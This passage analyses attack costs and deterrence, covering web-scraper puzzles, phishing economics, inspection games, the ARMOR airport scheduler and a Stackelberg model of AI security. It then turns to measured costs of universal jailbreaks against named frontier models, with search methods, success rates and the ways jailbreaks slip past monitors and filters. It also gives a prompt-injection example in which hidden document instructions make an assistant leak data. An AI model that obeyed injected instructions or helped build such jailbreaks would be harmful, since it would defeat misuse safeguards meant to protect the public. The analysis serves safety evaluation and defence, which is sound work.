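Anubis clearly helped some operators at first, including Codeberg, a non-profit host for software projects. *What Is Anubis?* (Pim, 2026), an article from a company that sells scraping services, describes how Codeberg had months of relief before reporting in August 2025 that scrapers had learned to solve the puzzles. The early success may have had little to do with the computing work each puzzle required, because a simple scraper that doesn't run the code on a web page can't attempt the puzzle at all. Neither can a person who has turned JavaScript off.

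Critics think the work required is too small to matter. Zakaria (2026) argues that a scraper can reuse the cookie it receives for solving the challenge, so the work per page falls to practically nothing, while a person has to wait. In an online discussion of flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, the commenter tptacek contrasts Anubis with slow password hashing, which burdens a thief far more than an honest user. With Anubis, a scraper needs only one solution to get in, just like an ordinary reader.

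A scraper has to do more computation if it keeps changing its network address. In a thread containing a comment by Philpax, one site operator described receiving over a million requests from more than 500,000 addresses, apparently hacked computers around the world. Others replied that such a scraper would have to solve a new Anubis challenge for each address. This would help the site enforce its ordinary limit on requests per address, because changing addresses to avoid the limit would take more computation.

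Even so, that price is small. If the desktop computer costs 5 cents an hour to run, 500,000 four-zero puzzles cost about 27 cents. Six zeros would raise this to about $69, but honest visitors would have to wait 10 seconds or more for their first page. If the computers are hacked, the scraper doesn't pay for the computing, as with Laurie and Clayton's spammers. The puzzle can still slow each machine down, which helps an operator who mainly wants to keep the server from being overwhelmed.

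### Attacks at scale and targeted attacks

Whether a small charge stops an attack depends largely on how much the attacker expects to earn from each target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, such as spam, from targeted attacks, which take separate work for each person. Doubling the number of people attacked adds little to the cost of a scalable attack but doubles the cost of a targeted one.

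One spam campaign that Herley discusses sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800, or $0.000008 per email. If its operators had paid $1 a day for each computer, even a one-second puzzle would have cost more than the average email earned. The return was much lower than Laurie and Clayton assumed, which suggests that their figure of 43 seconds was too pessimistic for some kinds of spam. But the campaign used infected machines, and their calculation for stolen computers doesn't depend on the return.

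An attacker who spends an hour at the minimum wage on each person can reach only 386 people for the same $2,800. A charge of a tenth of a cent per message would add little to the $7.25 that each hour already costs this attacker, but it would be 125 times the spammer's average revenue per message.

Herley cites an experiment in which 72% of people fell for a phishing email tailored to them, against 16% for a generic one. The tailored email was 4.5 times as effective, but a spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people for the same money. A targeted attacker therefore has to pick out people with unusually large amounts to steal. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) quotes Herley's explanation that so many careless people escape harm because "most users never see most attacks."

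Attackers have trouble identifying the people an attack would work on. Suppose a targeted attack costs $7.25 and brings in $725 when it succeeds, so the attacker breaks even at one success in 100. If the attack would work on only one person in 10,000, the attacker needs some visible sign that is at least 100 times as common among those people as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley (2016) notes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that even after decades of development, mammography gives a positive result only about 14 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it.

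If software does the same work for 5 cents, attacking people at random costs $500 per success and brings in $725, so the attacker no longer needs to select targets. People who were safe because they weren't worth an hour of a criminal's time lose that protection.

AI can already do much of this work. In a 2024 experiment with 101 participants, Heiding and colleagues had AI models research people online and write phishing emails to them without human help. The AI-written emails got 54% of recipients to click the link, the same share as emails written by human experts, while generic messages got 12%. These figures don't show how much money such a campaign would make, because clicking a link is only the first step in a theft.

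A small charge per message would do little to restore the old protection. A tenth of a cent would add only 2% to the cost of a 5-cent attack. Bringing the cost back to $7.25 would mean charging $7.20 for every email from a stranger, including legitimate ones.

Defenders may do better by acting later in the attack. Herley points out that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that banks can't reverse. A mule is usable only once or twice before banks start reversing the transfers. Thieves can therefore steal far more bank passwords than they can turn into cash, and cheaper phishing emails don't get them any more mules.

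## Airport checkpoints and police patrols: deterrence and inspection games

Puzzles and CAPTCHAs discourage attackers by making each attempt take more effort, while police patrols do so mainly by making each attempt riskier. Economists and political scientists have studied both kinds of deterrence for decades, and their work also considers how defenders respond to attackers. For example, police may patrol less if fewer people break the law.

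### Denial and punishment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder, writing about nuclear strategy around 1960, distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making success unlikely or difficult to achieve, as when an army fortifies its border. Deterrence by punishment relies on the prospect of being caught and punished, as when an army threatens to bomb an invader's cities.

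Effort-raising defences deter by denial. Detection-raising defences can deter by both denial and punishment, because a guard who catches a burglar on the way in prevents the theft and exposes the burglar to prison. The distinction matters for attackers who don't fear punishment. A terrorist who expects to die won't worry about a prison sentence, but might still call off an attack that a checkpoint would probably stop. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) even allows for attackers who gain something from the publicity of being caught by the police.

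### Certainty and severity

*Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats the chance of punishment and its size as separate government choices. In its model, people commit a crime if they expect to do better from it than from the alternatives, after allowing for the risk of punishment. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine both cost an offender $100 on average, but catching one offender in a hundred takes far fewer police than catching one in ten. Becker suggested combining the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible chance of catching people, as Franckx (2002) explains in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*.

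This advice works best if offenders dislike risk, because they then fear the rare $10,000 fine more than the frequent $1,000 one. But Becker recognised that people with experience of the courts tended to believe that offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. In the model, that could be true only of offenders who like taking risks.

Later research has mostly supported the view of people with experience of the courts. In a 2017 literature review, Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and far less that it responds to the severity of sentences. A review published by NSI, an American research company, ranks the likelihood of punishment as most important, followed by its speed and then its severity.

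Nagin makes a narrower claim in *Deterrence*, that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises an essay Nagin published in 2013, says that even draconian punishment is an ineffective deterrent if criminals think they have only a slim chance of getting caught, which is the situation Becker's advice would create. However, an earlier version of the summary quotes Nagin's conclusion that deterrent effects range from "none to seemingly very large".

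A tax experiment in Denmark, published by Henrik Kleven and colleagues in 2011, isolates the effect of certainty. The tax authority took a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The audits found that taxpayers had left out less than 1% of the income that employers, banks and others had already reported to the authority, but roughly 40% of the income that no one else reported.

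The following year the authority sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others said the authority would audit half of the recipients. Both led people to declare more self-reported income, and the letters promising a certain audit had the larger effect. Neither changed how much people declared of the income that employers and banks also reported, where evasion was already almost certain to be detected. The penalties for evasion were the same for everyone, so the letters changed only how likely people thought they were to get caught.

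### Deterring offenders and removing them

Catching offenders can also reduce crime without deterring anyone, because a burglar in prison can't break into houses. The National Institute of Justice says that prisons keep offenders off the street but are unlikely to deter future crime. Crime statistics alone often can't separate the two effects. If a city hires more police and burglaries fall, burglars may have become more cautious, or more of them may be in prison. The Danish letters avoid this problem because a letter doesn't physically prevent anyone from cheating.

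In the attempt model, only removal caps a persistent attacker's chance of success, so the cap would hold even for an AI agent that ignored the threat of sanctions. Deterrence requires the attacker to know about the risk, believe in it and care about what it would lose. A well-hidden camera may lead to many arrests but deter hardly anyone. A dummy camera can deter burglars until they find out it is fake.

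### A checkpoint as an inspection game

In Becker's model, the government sets the chance of getting caught. In an inspection game, the inspector chooses whether to inspect, and that choice depends on how often people break the rules.

Suppose a driver can smuggle a package through a checkpoint. A driver who smuggles gains *V* = 10 if the police don't search the car and loses *L* = 30 if they do. Either way, the effort of preparing and hiding the package reduces the driver's payoff by *c*. A search reduces the police's payoff by 1 but prevents 50 worth of harm if the car contains a package. Neither side knows what the other will do.

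Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the police searched every car, nobody would smuggle and the searches would be a waste, but if they never searched, everyone would smuggle and searching would be worthwhile. The stable outcome is a mixed Nash equilibrium, where each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

Let *q* be the chance of a search. A smuggler's average gain is (1 − *q*)*V* − *qL* − *c*, which is zero when

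*q* = (*V* − *c*)/(*V* + *L*).

With *c* = 0 this is 10/40, or 25%. If the police searched less often than that, every driver would smuggle, and if they searched more often, nobody would. For the police, a search costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 50 times the chance that the car contains a package, so searching breaks even when that chance is 1/50, or 2%.

If the defender makes packages harder to hide, raising *c* to 2, the equilibrium search rate falls to 20% (8/40). The smuggling rate stays at 2%, because it depends only on the resources a search takes and the harm it prevents. The extra effort of hiding a package makes smuggling less attractive, but the police respond by searching fewer cars, which leaves the driver exactly as tempted as before.

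The police don't even save money overall. They spend 0.05 less per car on searches, but more of the packages get through. The table shows this and the effects of some other changes.

| Change to the game | Chance of a search | Chance of smuggling | Search costs per car | Harm per car | Total per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*c* = 0) | 25% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Effort raised to 2 | 20% | 2% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
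| Smuggler's loss tripled to 90 | 10% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Cost of a search halved to 0.5 | 25% | 1% | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Effort raised above 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tsebelis (1990) also concluded that, under a wide variety of conditions, a more severe penalty has no effect on criminal behaviour in equilibrium. This offers one explanation for why researchers have had trouble finding an effect of harsher sentences. Potential criminals may be perfectly rational, but the police enforce the law less when penalties go up.

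Halving the cost of a search halves the smuggling rate, because searching is then worthwhile even if half as many cars contain a package. Making smuggling take more effort also stops it once the effort exceeds 10, because smuggling then isn't worth doing even with no police on the road.

### Objections to the equilibrium

Real people may not reason this way. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the prediction on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money by answering quiz questions, then played 30 rounds in groups of four. Each group had two people who could steal from each other and two inspectors who each watched one of them. For each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspectors spent 5 points on each inspection and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft.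 A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

In equilibrium, people would steal half the time under either punishment, and inspectors would inspect 83% of the time under the lower punishment and 20% under the higher one. In the experiment, the higher punishment reduced both thefts and inspections. It affected thefts more strongly, and inspectors responded less than the theory predicted. In a separate analysis, *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) found that people learned only slowly in this kind of game.

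Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they are not fully rational. If inspectors are slow to cut back inspections, making violations take more effort should also reduce them for a while, although the experiment varied only the punishment. Inspectors did seem to respond in the direction Tsebelis predicted, inspecting less when punishments for violations were harsher. But the claim that this cancels the whole benefit of harsher punishment looks too strong.

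Other objections concern the design of the game. Franckx describes how the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen disputed Tsebelis's argument in 1992, saying that real choices are usually a matter of degree. A smuggler can carry less, and the police can search more or less thoroughly. When both sides can adjust by small amounts, penalties do affect the level of crime.

Franckx then examined an intermediate case, in which someone chooses among several levels of compliance. A factory, for example, might choose between no filter, a cheap filter and a good one. Small changes in the fines don't affect how often the factory picks each option, but a large change can alter which options it considers or lead it to settle on one permanently. Raising the smuggler's effort above 10 in the table is a large change of this sort.

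The result also assumes that the inspector gains nothing from the penalty. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) argues that the two sides' payoffs are not really independent, particularly in tax evasion. Suppose the police could keep the smuggler's loss of 30 as a fine. Catching a smuggler would then be worth 80 to them instead of 50, and the equilibrium smuggling rate would fall from 2% to 1.25%. Tripling the fine would reduce it to about 0.7%.

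### Announcing a search rate and keeping to it

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also objected that police normally announce a policy and keep to it, rather than deciding afresh about each car. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding.

If the police commit to searching 26% of cars, smugglers lose 0.4 on average, so rational drivers stop smuggling. The police then spend 0.26 per car on searches and suffer no harm, whereas without commitment searches and harm total 1 per car. The search rate is almost the same in both cases, but commitment improves the outcome because drivers can rely on the rate staying there even when nobody is smuggling.

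If the police can commit to a search rate, raising smugglers' effort is useful again. If *c* is 2, searching 21% of cars is enough, and the police keep the whole saving of 0.05 per car because smuggling doesn't return. Raising a smuggler's loss to 90 cuts the required rate to about 11%, so Becker's case for high penalties and few inspections also holds again in this version of the game.

Keeping to the policy is hard, because the police must go on searching cars that almost certainly contain nothing. They could save 0.26 per car by stopping the searches, but drivers who noticed would start smuggling again. A legal duty to inspect or a fixed budget can help. So can a long career, since an inspector who will face many potential offenders has a reputation to protect. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) studies that situation. The idea of committing in advance goes back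 at least to 1966, when the mathematician Michael Maschler applied it to inspections with a limited number of visits. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as any visits remain.

A search rate only slightly above the threshold is also risky if the police have underestimated how much smugglers gain from a successful trip. Suppose a trip is really worth 15 to them. The threshold is then 33%, so searching 26% of cars leaves smuggling profitable for every driver. The expected harm would be 37 per car until the police noticed and searched more. A sensible inspector would therefore leave a wider margin, even though that means searching more cars.

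Attackers may also be unable to observe the policy, a concern that affects software already in use at airports. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that in many security games, the best strategy for a defender to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker can't observe it. In these games, the defender doesn't need to know how much the attacker can see.

### Random checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

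Police can announce how often checkpoints appear without revealing where they will be. At Los Angeles International Airport, the police used to set up one checkpoint a day, leave it in place all day and move it between roads in a fixed sequence. A checkpoint that rotates among three roads covers each a third of the time, but anyone who has worked out the sequence can always avoid it. Choosing the road at random each day gives every attacker a one in three chance of meeting the checkpoint, with no additional police.

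*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of why a fixed defence doesn't last. Two routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. The attacker gains 3 from each undetected attack and loses 1 from each detected one. Wherever the sensor is, the attacker will prefer the other route, and the defender will then want to move the sensor. An attacker who can see the sensor gains 3 by taking the unguarded route. An attacker who knows only that the sensor is equally likely to be on either route gains 1 on average from attacking each, and so 2 from attacking both. Hiding the sensor's location therefore reduces the attacker's gain by a third.

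In August 2007 the airport police began choosing checkpoints with ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), a program developed at the University of Southern California. From November they also used it to assign bomb-sniffing dogs to the airport's eight terminals. The airport handled more than 60 million passengers a year, and the authorities had already arrested several people for plotting to attack it.

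As Pita and colleagues explain, ARMOR needs estimates of how much damage an attack through each road could do and how likely a checkpoint there is to catch the attacker. Heavy traffic lowers that chance. The police also describe several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-financed terrorists, and estimate how likely each type is. The program assumes that the police first set the probability of using each checkpoint schedule, and that attackers then respond. For any set of probabilities, it works out where each type of attacker would strike, if at all. It looks for the set that leaves the police best off after the attackers have responded, and uses those probabilities to draw the actual schedule at random.

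Suppose the police can put checkpoints on two of three roads. Roads A and B lead to valuable targets, and road C doesn't. In one illustration, ARMOR picks A and B together 70% of the time, A and C 15% of the time, and B and C 15% of the time. An attacker therefore meets a checkpoint 85% of the time on either A or B, and 30% of the time on C. Choosing each pair equally often would cover every road two-thirds of the time, which would waste police on C.

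Officers can override the schedule, for instance when they have intelligence about a particular road. The program warns them when an override conflicts with its calculations, because frequent changes would make the schedule less effective. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that in practice the police did not change the recommended schedules.

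### Evidence on whether ARMOR worked

Much of the evidence for ARMOR comes from its own model. Pita and colleagues calculated that three dogs scheduled by ARMOR would protect the terminals better than six dogs assigned to terminals with equal probability. For one Friday, the three dogs scored 1.37 and the six scored −1.47, on a scale based on the police's estimates of what was at stake. The calculation assumes that these estimates are right and that attackers behave as they do in the model.

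Taylor and colleagues also report laboratory experiments in which people played a game about pirates guarding treasure, modelled on an attack on an airport terminal. ARMOR's schedules gave the defender better results than schedules with equal probabilities, whether the players knew everything about the defence or nothing. This supports the program's assumptions about behaviour, though volunteers playing for small payments may not behave like terrorists.

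In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, which led to five arrests. One car contained 22 guns. Taylor and colleagues call these results encouraging but inconclusive. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, and figures on earlier arrests were too sensitive for researchers to see. The police had also received more money and were running several checkpoints at once instead of one, so they would probably have found more weapons with any schedule. The results also don't show whether the checkpoints deterred anyone.

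Deterrence is harder to measure because it would require counting attacks that never happened. Switching ARMOR on and off for comparison could endanger passengers. Even if attacks on the airport fell, attackers might have chosen another target. Taylor and colleagues would count that as a success for the airport, but it wouldn't make the public any safer.

The airport's police director said that the system "makes travelers safer", and Israeli transport security specialists considered it a key part of the airport's defences. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), an overview from the research programme behind ARMOR, reports that the police kept using the system for ten years after internal evaluations. It also acknowledges that the system was hard to evaluate because attacks were rare.

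Similar programs later scheduled air marshals and coast guard patrols. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), only one such program, TRUSTS, had received a real evaluation in the field. It planned patrols on the Los Angeles Metro, partly to catch passengers travelling without a ticket. Fare dodging, unlike attacks on airports, is common enough to measure.

### When it pays to attack an AI system

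*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) applies the idea that the defender commits first to AI security. The defender looks for flaws in AI systems and repairs them, rather than inspecting people. For example, a flaw might let an attacker hide instructions in a document so that an AI assistant reading it leaks private information.

In the model, the defender first decides how much to invest in testing and in repair. The attacker sees this and chooses how much effort to put into searching for a flaw, all of which must be spent up front. Both sides then race to find the flaw. The attacker can't exploit it if the defender finds it first, but otherwise can use it from the time they find it until the defender repairs it.

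Suppose the defender finds flaws at rate *m* and repairs a successful attack at rate *μ*, so that an attacker who wins can use the flaw for 1/*μ* units of time on average. Each unit of time is worth *v* to the attacker. A small amount of search effort wins the race with a chance of about *r*/*m* per unit of effort, where *r* measures how productive the attacker's searching is. The first unit of effort is therefore worth about *vr*/(*mμ*). If it costs *k*, the attacker stays away when

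*mμ* ≥ *vr*/*k*.

The defender can reach this point by finding flaws faster, repairing them faster, or both. But if automation cuts the effort of searching to a tenth, the product *mμ* has to become ten times larger. For example, the defender could become about 3.2 times as fast at both finding and repairing flaws.

Majumdar and Chavan illustrate this with a defender who starts with both rates at 1 and loses 8 for each unit of time that an attacker can use the flaw. The defender can buy faster discovery at 0.6 per unit and faster repair at 1.2. For the attacker, *v* is 4 and *r* is 1. If a unit of effort costs the attacker at least 4, attacks stop without further investment. If it costs less than 4 but at least 0.6, it is worthwhile for the defender to buy enough to stop all attacks. Below 0.6, the defender does better to tolerate some attacks. The table's values follow from the model's formulas,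 and its total costs include investment and expected losses.

| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Chance of a successful attack | Expected time the flaw is usable | Defender's total cost | Total cost if repair can't be improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 73% | 0.30 | 4.10 | 6.57 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.25 | 3.71 | 5.73 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 2.58 | 3.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Faster repair doesn't change the 0.6 threshold, but it cuts the defender's cost of deterrence there by about a quarter. It also helps when attacks continue. At an attacker's cost of 0.25, faster repair leaves the chance of a successful attack at 58% but reduces the expected time that an attacker can use the flaw from 0.58 to 0.25.

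These results are mathematical, and the accompanying simulations check the formulas, not real behaviour. Majumdar and Chavan chose the numbers for illustration rather than fitting them to attack data, so the thresholds of 0.6 and 4 are not estimates of how much a real attack would have to cost in dollars.

The model also assumes that repairs work, and a related part of the paper assumes that later updates don't undo them. In practice, further training can weaken an AI model's earlier safeguards. If repairs do last and each round of testing has at least some minimum chance of finding any given flaw, a defender with a finite list of flaws will eventually fix them all. How long that takes depends heavily on how many flaws each repair fixes. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws in ten equal families, and each round tests one flaw at random. Repairing flaws one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average,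 while repairs that each fix a whole family take about 29. If longer conversations and new tools keep adding flaws, the defender may never have fixed all of them at once, even if each one is eventually fixed.

The attacker in this model never faces a penalty. Losing the race only wastes the effort already spent, so all the deterrence is by denial. The required speed of discovery and repair therefore grows without limit as searching takes less effort.

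## Jailbreaks of AI models, measured in expert hours and dollars

Majumdar and Chavan chose their attacker's costs for illustration, but researchers have started to measure such costs for jailbreaks of AI models. They record how much time or money a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) needs to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In the attempt model, the result is an estimate of *c*/*s*, the average cost of a success. It doesn't cover the attacker's chance of being caught, *d*, or the loss that would follow, *L*.

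Most of these tests look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. Someone trying to build a weapon would have many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one wouldn't help much.

### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each model to help with biological misuse. This took 10 minutes for the first model, because a publicly known vulnerability still worked. The second model required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of safeguards, including safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

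The comparison rests on one jailbreak for each of two unnamed models, in one of the most heavily defended domains. Elsewhere the institute found much less progress. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and testers could often jailbreak models much more easily on subjects other than biology. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack either. In data from a public competition, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined.

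By 2026, the best safeguards took longer to break. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, says in a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that his team typically needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-defended models. FAR.AI is a non-profit that tests AI systems for developers and governments.

The UK institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. At $100 an hour, an expert's work would cost $17 for ten minutes, $700 for seven hours and $8,000 for two 40-hour weeks. AI agents saved expert labour in the RSA records of September 2026, so a safeguard that takes an expert weeks to defeat may offer much less protection once software can do the expert's job.

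### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI measures the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. Its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, compares four leading models under the same conditions: Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. A program put together 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The team also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

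Trying every candidate on every request would have been too expensive, so the team tested them in three rounds. In each domain, a candidate first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, and then on at least 12 of another 24. Candidates that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests. Timm and colleagues call a candidate universal for a model and domain if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

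A response counted as a success only if it was detailed, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful points on a checklist. An AI model graded the responses. In a comparison with people's judgements of 600 responses, it counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 24% of the successes, so the team may have found more jailbreaks than it counted.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
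|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per jailbreak found by random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
| Estimated cost of finding a first jailbreak in one domain, outside biology | $102–$206 | $307–$581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

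On Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points that the random search had found, but far more reliably.

Repeating a request without a jailbreak rarely worked. The team sent each model all 360 requests in plain form, ten times each. Grok answered 15 of the requests at least once, Gemini and GPT answered one each, and Claude answered none. The repeated attempts were far from independent, since a model that refuses a plain request once will probably refuse it again.

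### Two prices for the same jailbreak

The prices of $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing what the team spent on the random search by the number of jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and some of the 63 that worked on Grok may be minor variants of one another.

Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a first jailbreak and confirm, with about 100 test requests, that it works reliably. In the cyber domain, Grok's average price was $24, but the estimated cost of a first jailbreak was $206. That estimate assumes that the attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and drops the poor ones. An attacker who ran the full test on every candidate would spend $954.

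None of the 1,500 candidates was universal in biology for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain, but the technical results don't support this.

The $14,200 for Claude and GPT is a statistical lower limit, because the search found no jailbreak for either. If 1,000 independent candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 candidates of that kind would work. Timm and colleagues use this reasoning to calculate the least an attacker using their method should expect to spend. The true cost could be much higher, or there may be no such jailbreak to find. An attacker with a better method might pay less. The limit is the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok, so it can't show which of those defences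 is strongest.

### What the prices leave out

FAR.AI's prices cover only the fees for querying the models, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They exclude labour and the cost of replacing accounts that the developer bans. An attacker who lost two accounts while searching for a Grok jailbreak, and paid $50 to replace each, would spend $158 instead of $58.

The figures are therefore more useful for ranking models than for predicting what a particular attacker would pay. The ranking stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions, although the dollar amounts changed. For example, requiring stronger proof that a jailbreak is reliable raised the estimated cost for every model.

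The team also didn't check whether the models' answers were correct, which matters because a jailbreak can make a model less capable. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution about an ETH Zurich study in which jailbreaking a model that had learned to refuse mathematics questions reduced its accuracy by up to 92%. More recent work at Anthropic found that this loss had almost disappeared in newer models, so Gleave advises developers not to rely on it for safety.

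The leaderboard excluded automated search that adapts to a model's responses. Such search can reduce the expert labour needed to defeat even strong safeguards, although it takes many more queries.

### Sharing the cost

Users of a jailbreak can share the one-off cost of finding it. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find, each person's share is $14. For a $58 jailbreak, the share is about 6 cents. Salting prevents this kind of saving with stolen password files, but a universal jailbreak works for anyone with access to the same model and safeguards.

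Sharing a jailbreak also makes the developer more likely to find out about it. Gleave says that retraining a main model is slow and expensive but that developers can cheaply retrain the separate filters around it. He compares jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. An attacker may be able to use one quietly for some time, but large-scale use attracts attention and leads to a patch.

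Suppose each use has a 1% chance of revealing the jailbreak to the developer, who fixes the weakness immediately. The jailbreak then lasts for 100 uses on average, so one that cost $14,000 to find costs $140 per use. If the chance is 10%, it lasts for ten uses on average and costs $1,400 per use. A $58 jailbreak would cost 58 cents per use at a 1% chance and $5.80 at 10%.

The cost per use is the cost of finding the jailbreak multiplied by the chance that a use reveals it. Making jailbreaks ten times as expensive to find therefore raises the cost per use as much as making the developer ten times as likely to notice each use, and doing both raises it 100-fold. As with Schechter and Smith's thief, detection can limit the damage even if nobody identifies the attacker.

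This depends on how thorough the repair is. If the developer blocks one wording and a small change gets round it, the next jailbreak will take far less effort to find than the first. The safeguards must also detect harmful use. If a jailbreak gets past the monitors as well as the model's refusal training, the developer may learn about it only when somebody reports it.

### Moving to the weakest model

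An attacker can also try another model. Outside biology, Grok was the cheapest of the four to jailbreak, at $58. If Anthropic made Claude cost $1 million to jailbreak, an attacker who could get equally good help from Grok would still pay $58. If SpaceXAI instead brought Grok up to Claude's level, Gemini would become the cheapest of the four, at $278. Strong safeguards therefore matter most for abilities that the more weakly protected models lack.

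*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* treats the search for a weak model as a race. An attacker who tries several models may find one that helps, give up, or attract the attention of security staff. Each extra model gives another developer a chance to notice the attacker, but a suspicious developer currently has no routine way to track the attacker across other companies' services.

To raise the lowest price, Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard for all developers, under which a model should resist known or easily discoverable jailbreaks of the kinds they tested. They argue that developers could meet this standard with published methods that other companies already use, such as separate filters for a model's inputs and outputs, and monitors that read its reasoning before it answers.

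The results for biology suggest that this is feasible. All four models resisted every candidate there, which Gleave attributes to developers working on biology first and having more time to refine their safeguards. Ten of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks in biology for the previous version of Grok, and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as the previous version, or more.

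Gleave estimates that developing safeguards good enough for a public model takes about a year. Deciding which requests to refuse is also harder in some domains than in others. A company can refuse many biology questions without losing much business, but legitimate programming can look very similar to preparing an attack on a computer network.

### From effort to risk

The number of attacks a safeguard prevents depends on how many people would try and how much effort they would put in, as well as on the hours or dollars a jailbreak takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine these quantities. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example is for a hypothetical company's AI assistant and concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than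 $30,000 to spend.

The company first has a red team attempt a set of harmful requests and records how long each member takes to get past the safeguards. Experts then estimate how many people attempt an attack each year, how long they are willing to persist, and how their chance of success grows with the time they put in. Safeguards delay that growth. If an attacker needs 30 days to collect and use the model's answers, and getting past the safeguards takes another 20, their chance of success on day 50 is what it would have been on day 30 without the safeguards.

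The expected harm per year is

*R* = *nH* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) *dt*,

where *n* is the number of attempts per year and *H* is the average harm from a successful one. The chance of success after spending time *t* is *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how attackers differ in the time they are willing to spend. The company calculates *R* with the safeguarded assistant and again without any assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

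The hypothetical company counts account bans as extra time. Red-teamers who would have been banned keep their accounts, but the company adds to their total the time a separate team needed to get round a ban. A ban therefore works like the re-entry fee *r* in the attempt model and doesn't cap the chance of eventual success. The company also reports the worst offenders to the police, but it doesn't count the attackers who would stop for fear of arrest, which makes its estimate more cautious.

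### Whether attackers give up

This example shows how much the number of successful attacks can depend on attackers' patience. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack. With an assistant that has no safeguards, the project takes three months, and anyone who completes it has a 10% chance of success. One attacker in five is willing to continue for three months, and this share falls tenfold with every further six months. The table shows the expected number of successful attacks.

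| Situation | Time needed | Share who persist | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 21 months | 0.02% | 0.002 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 3 months | 20% | 2 |
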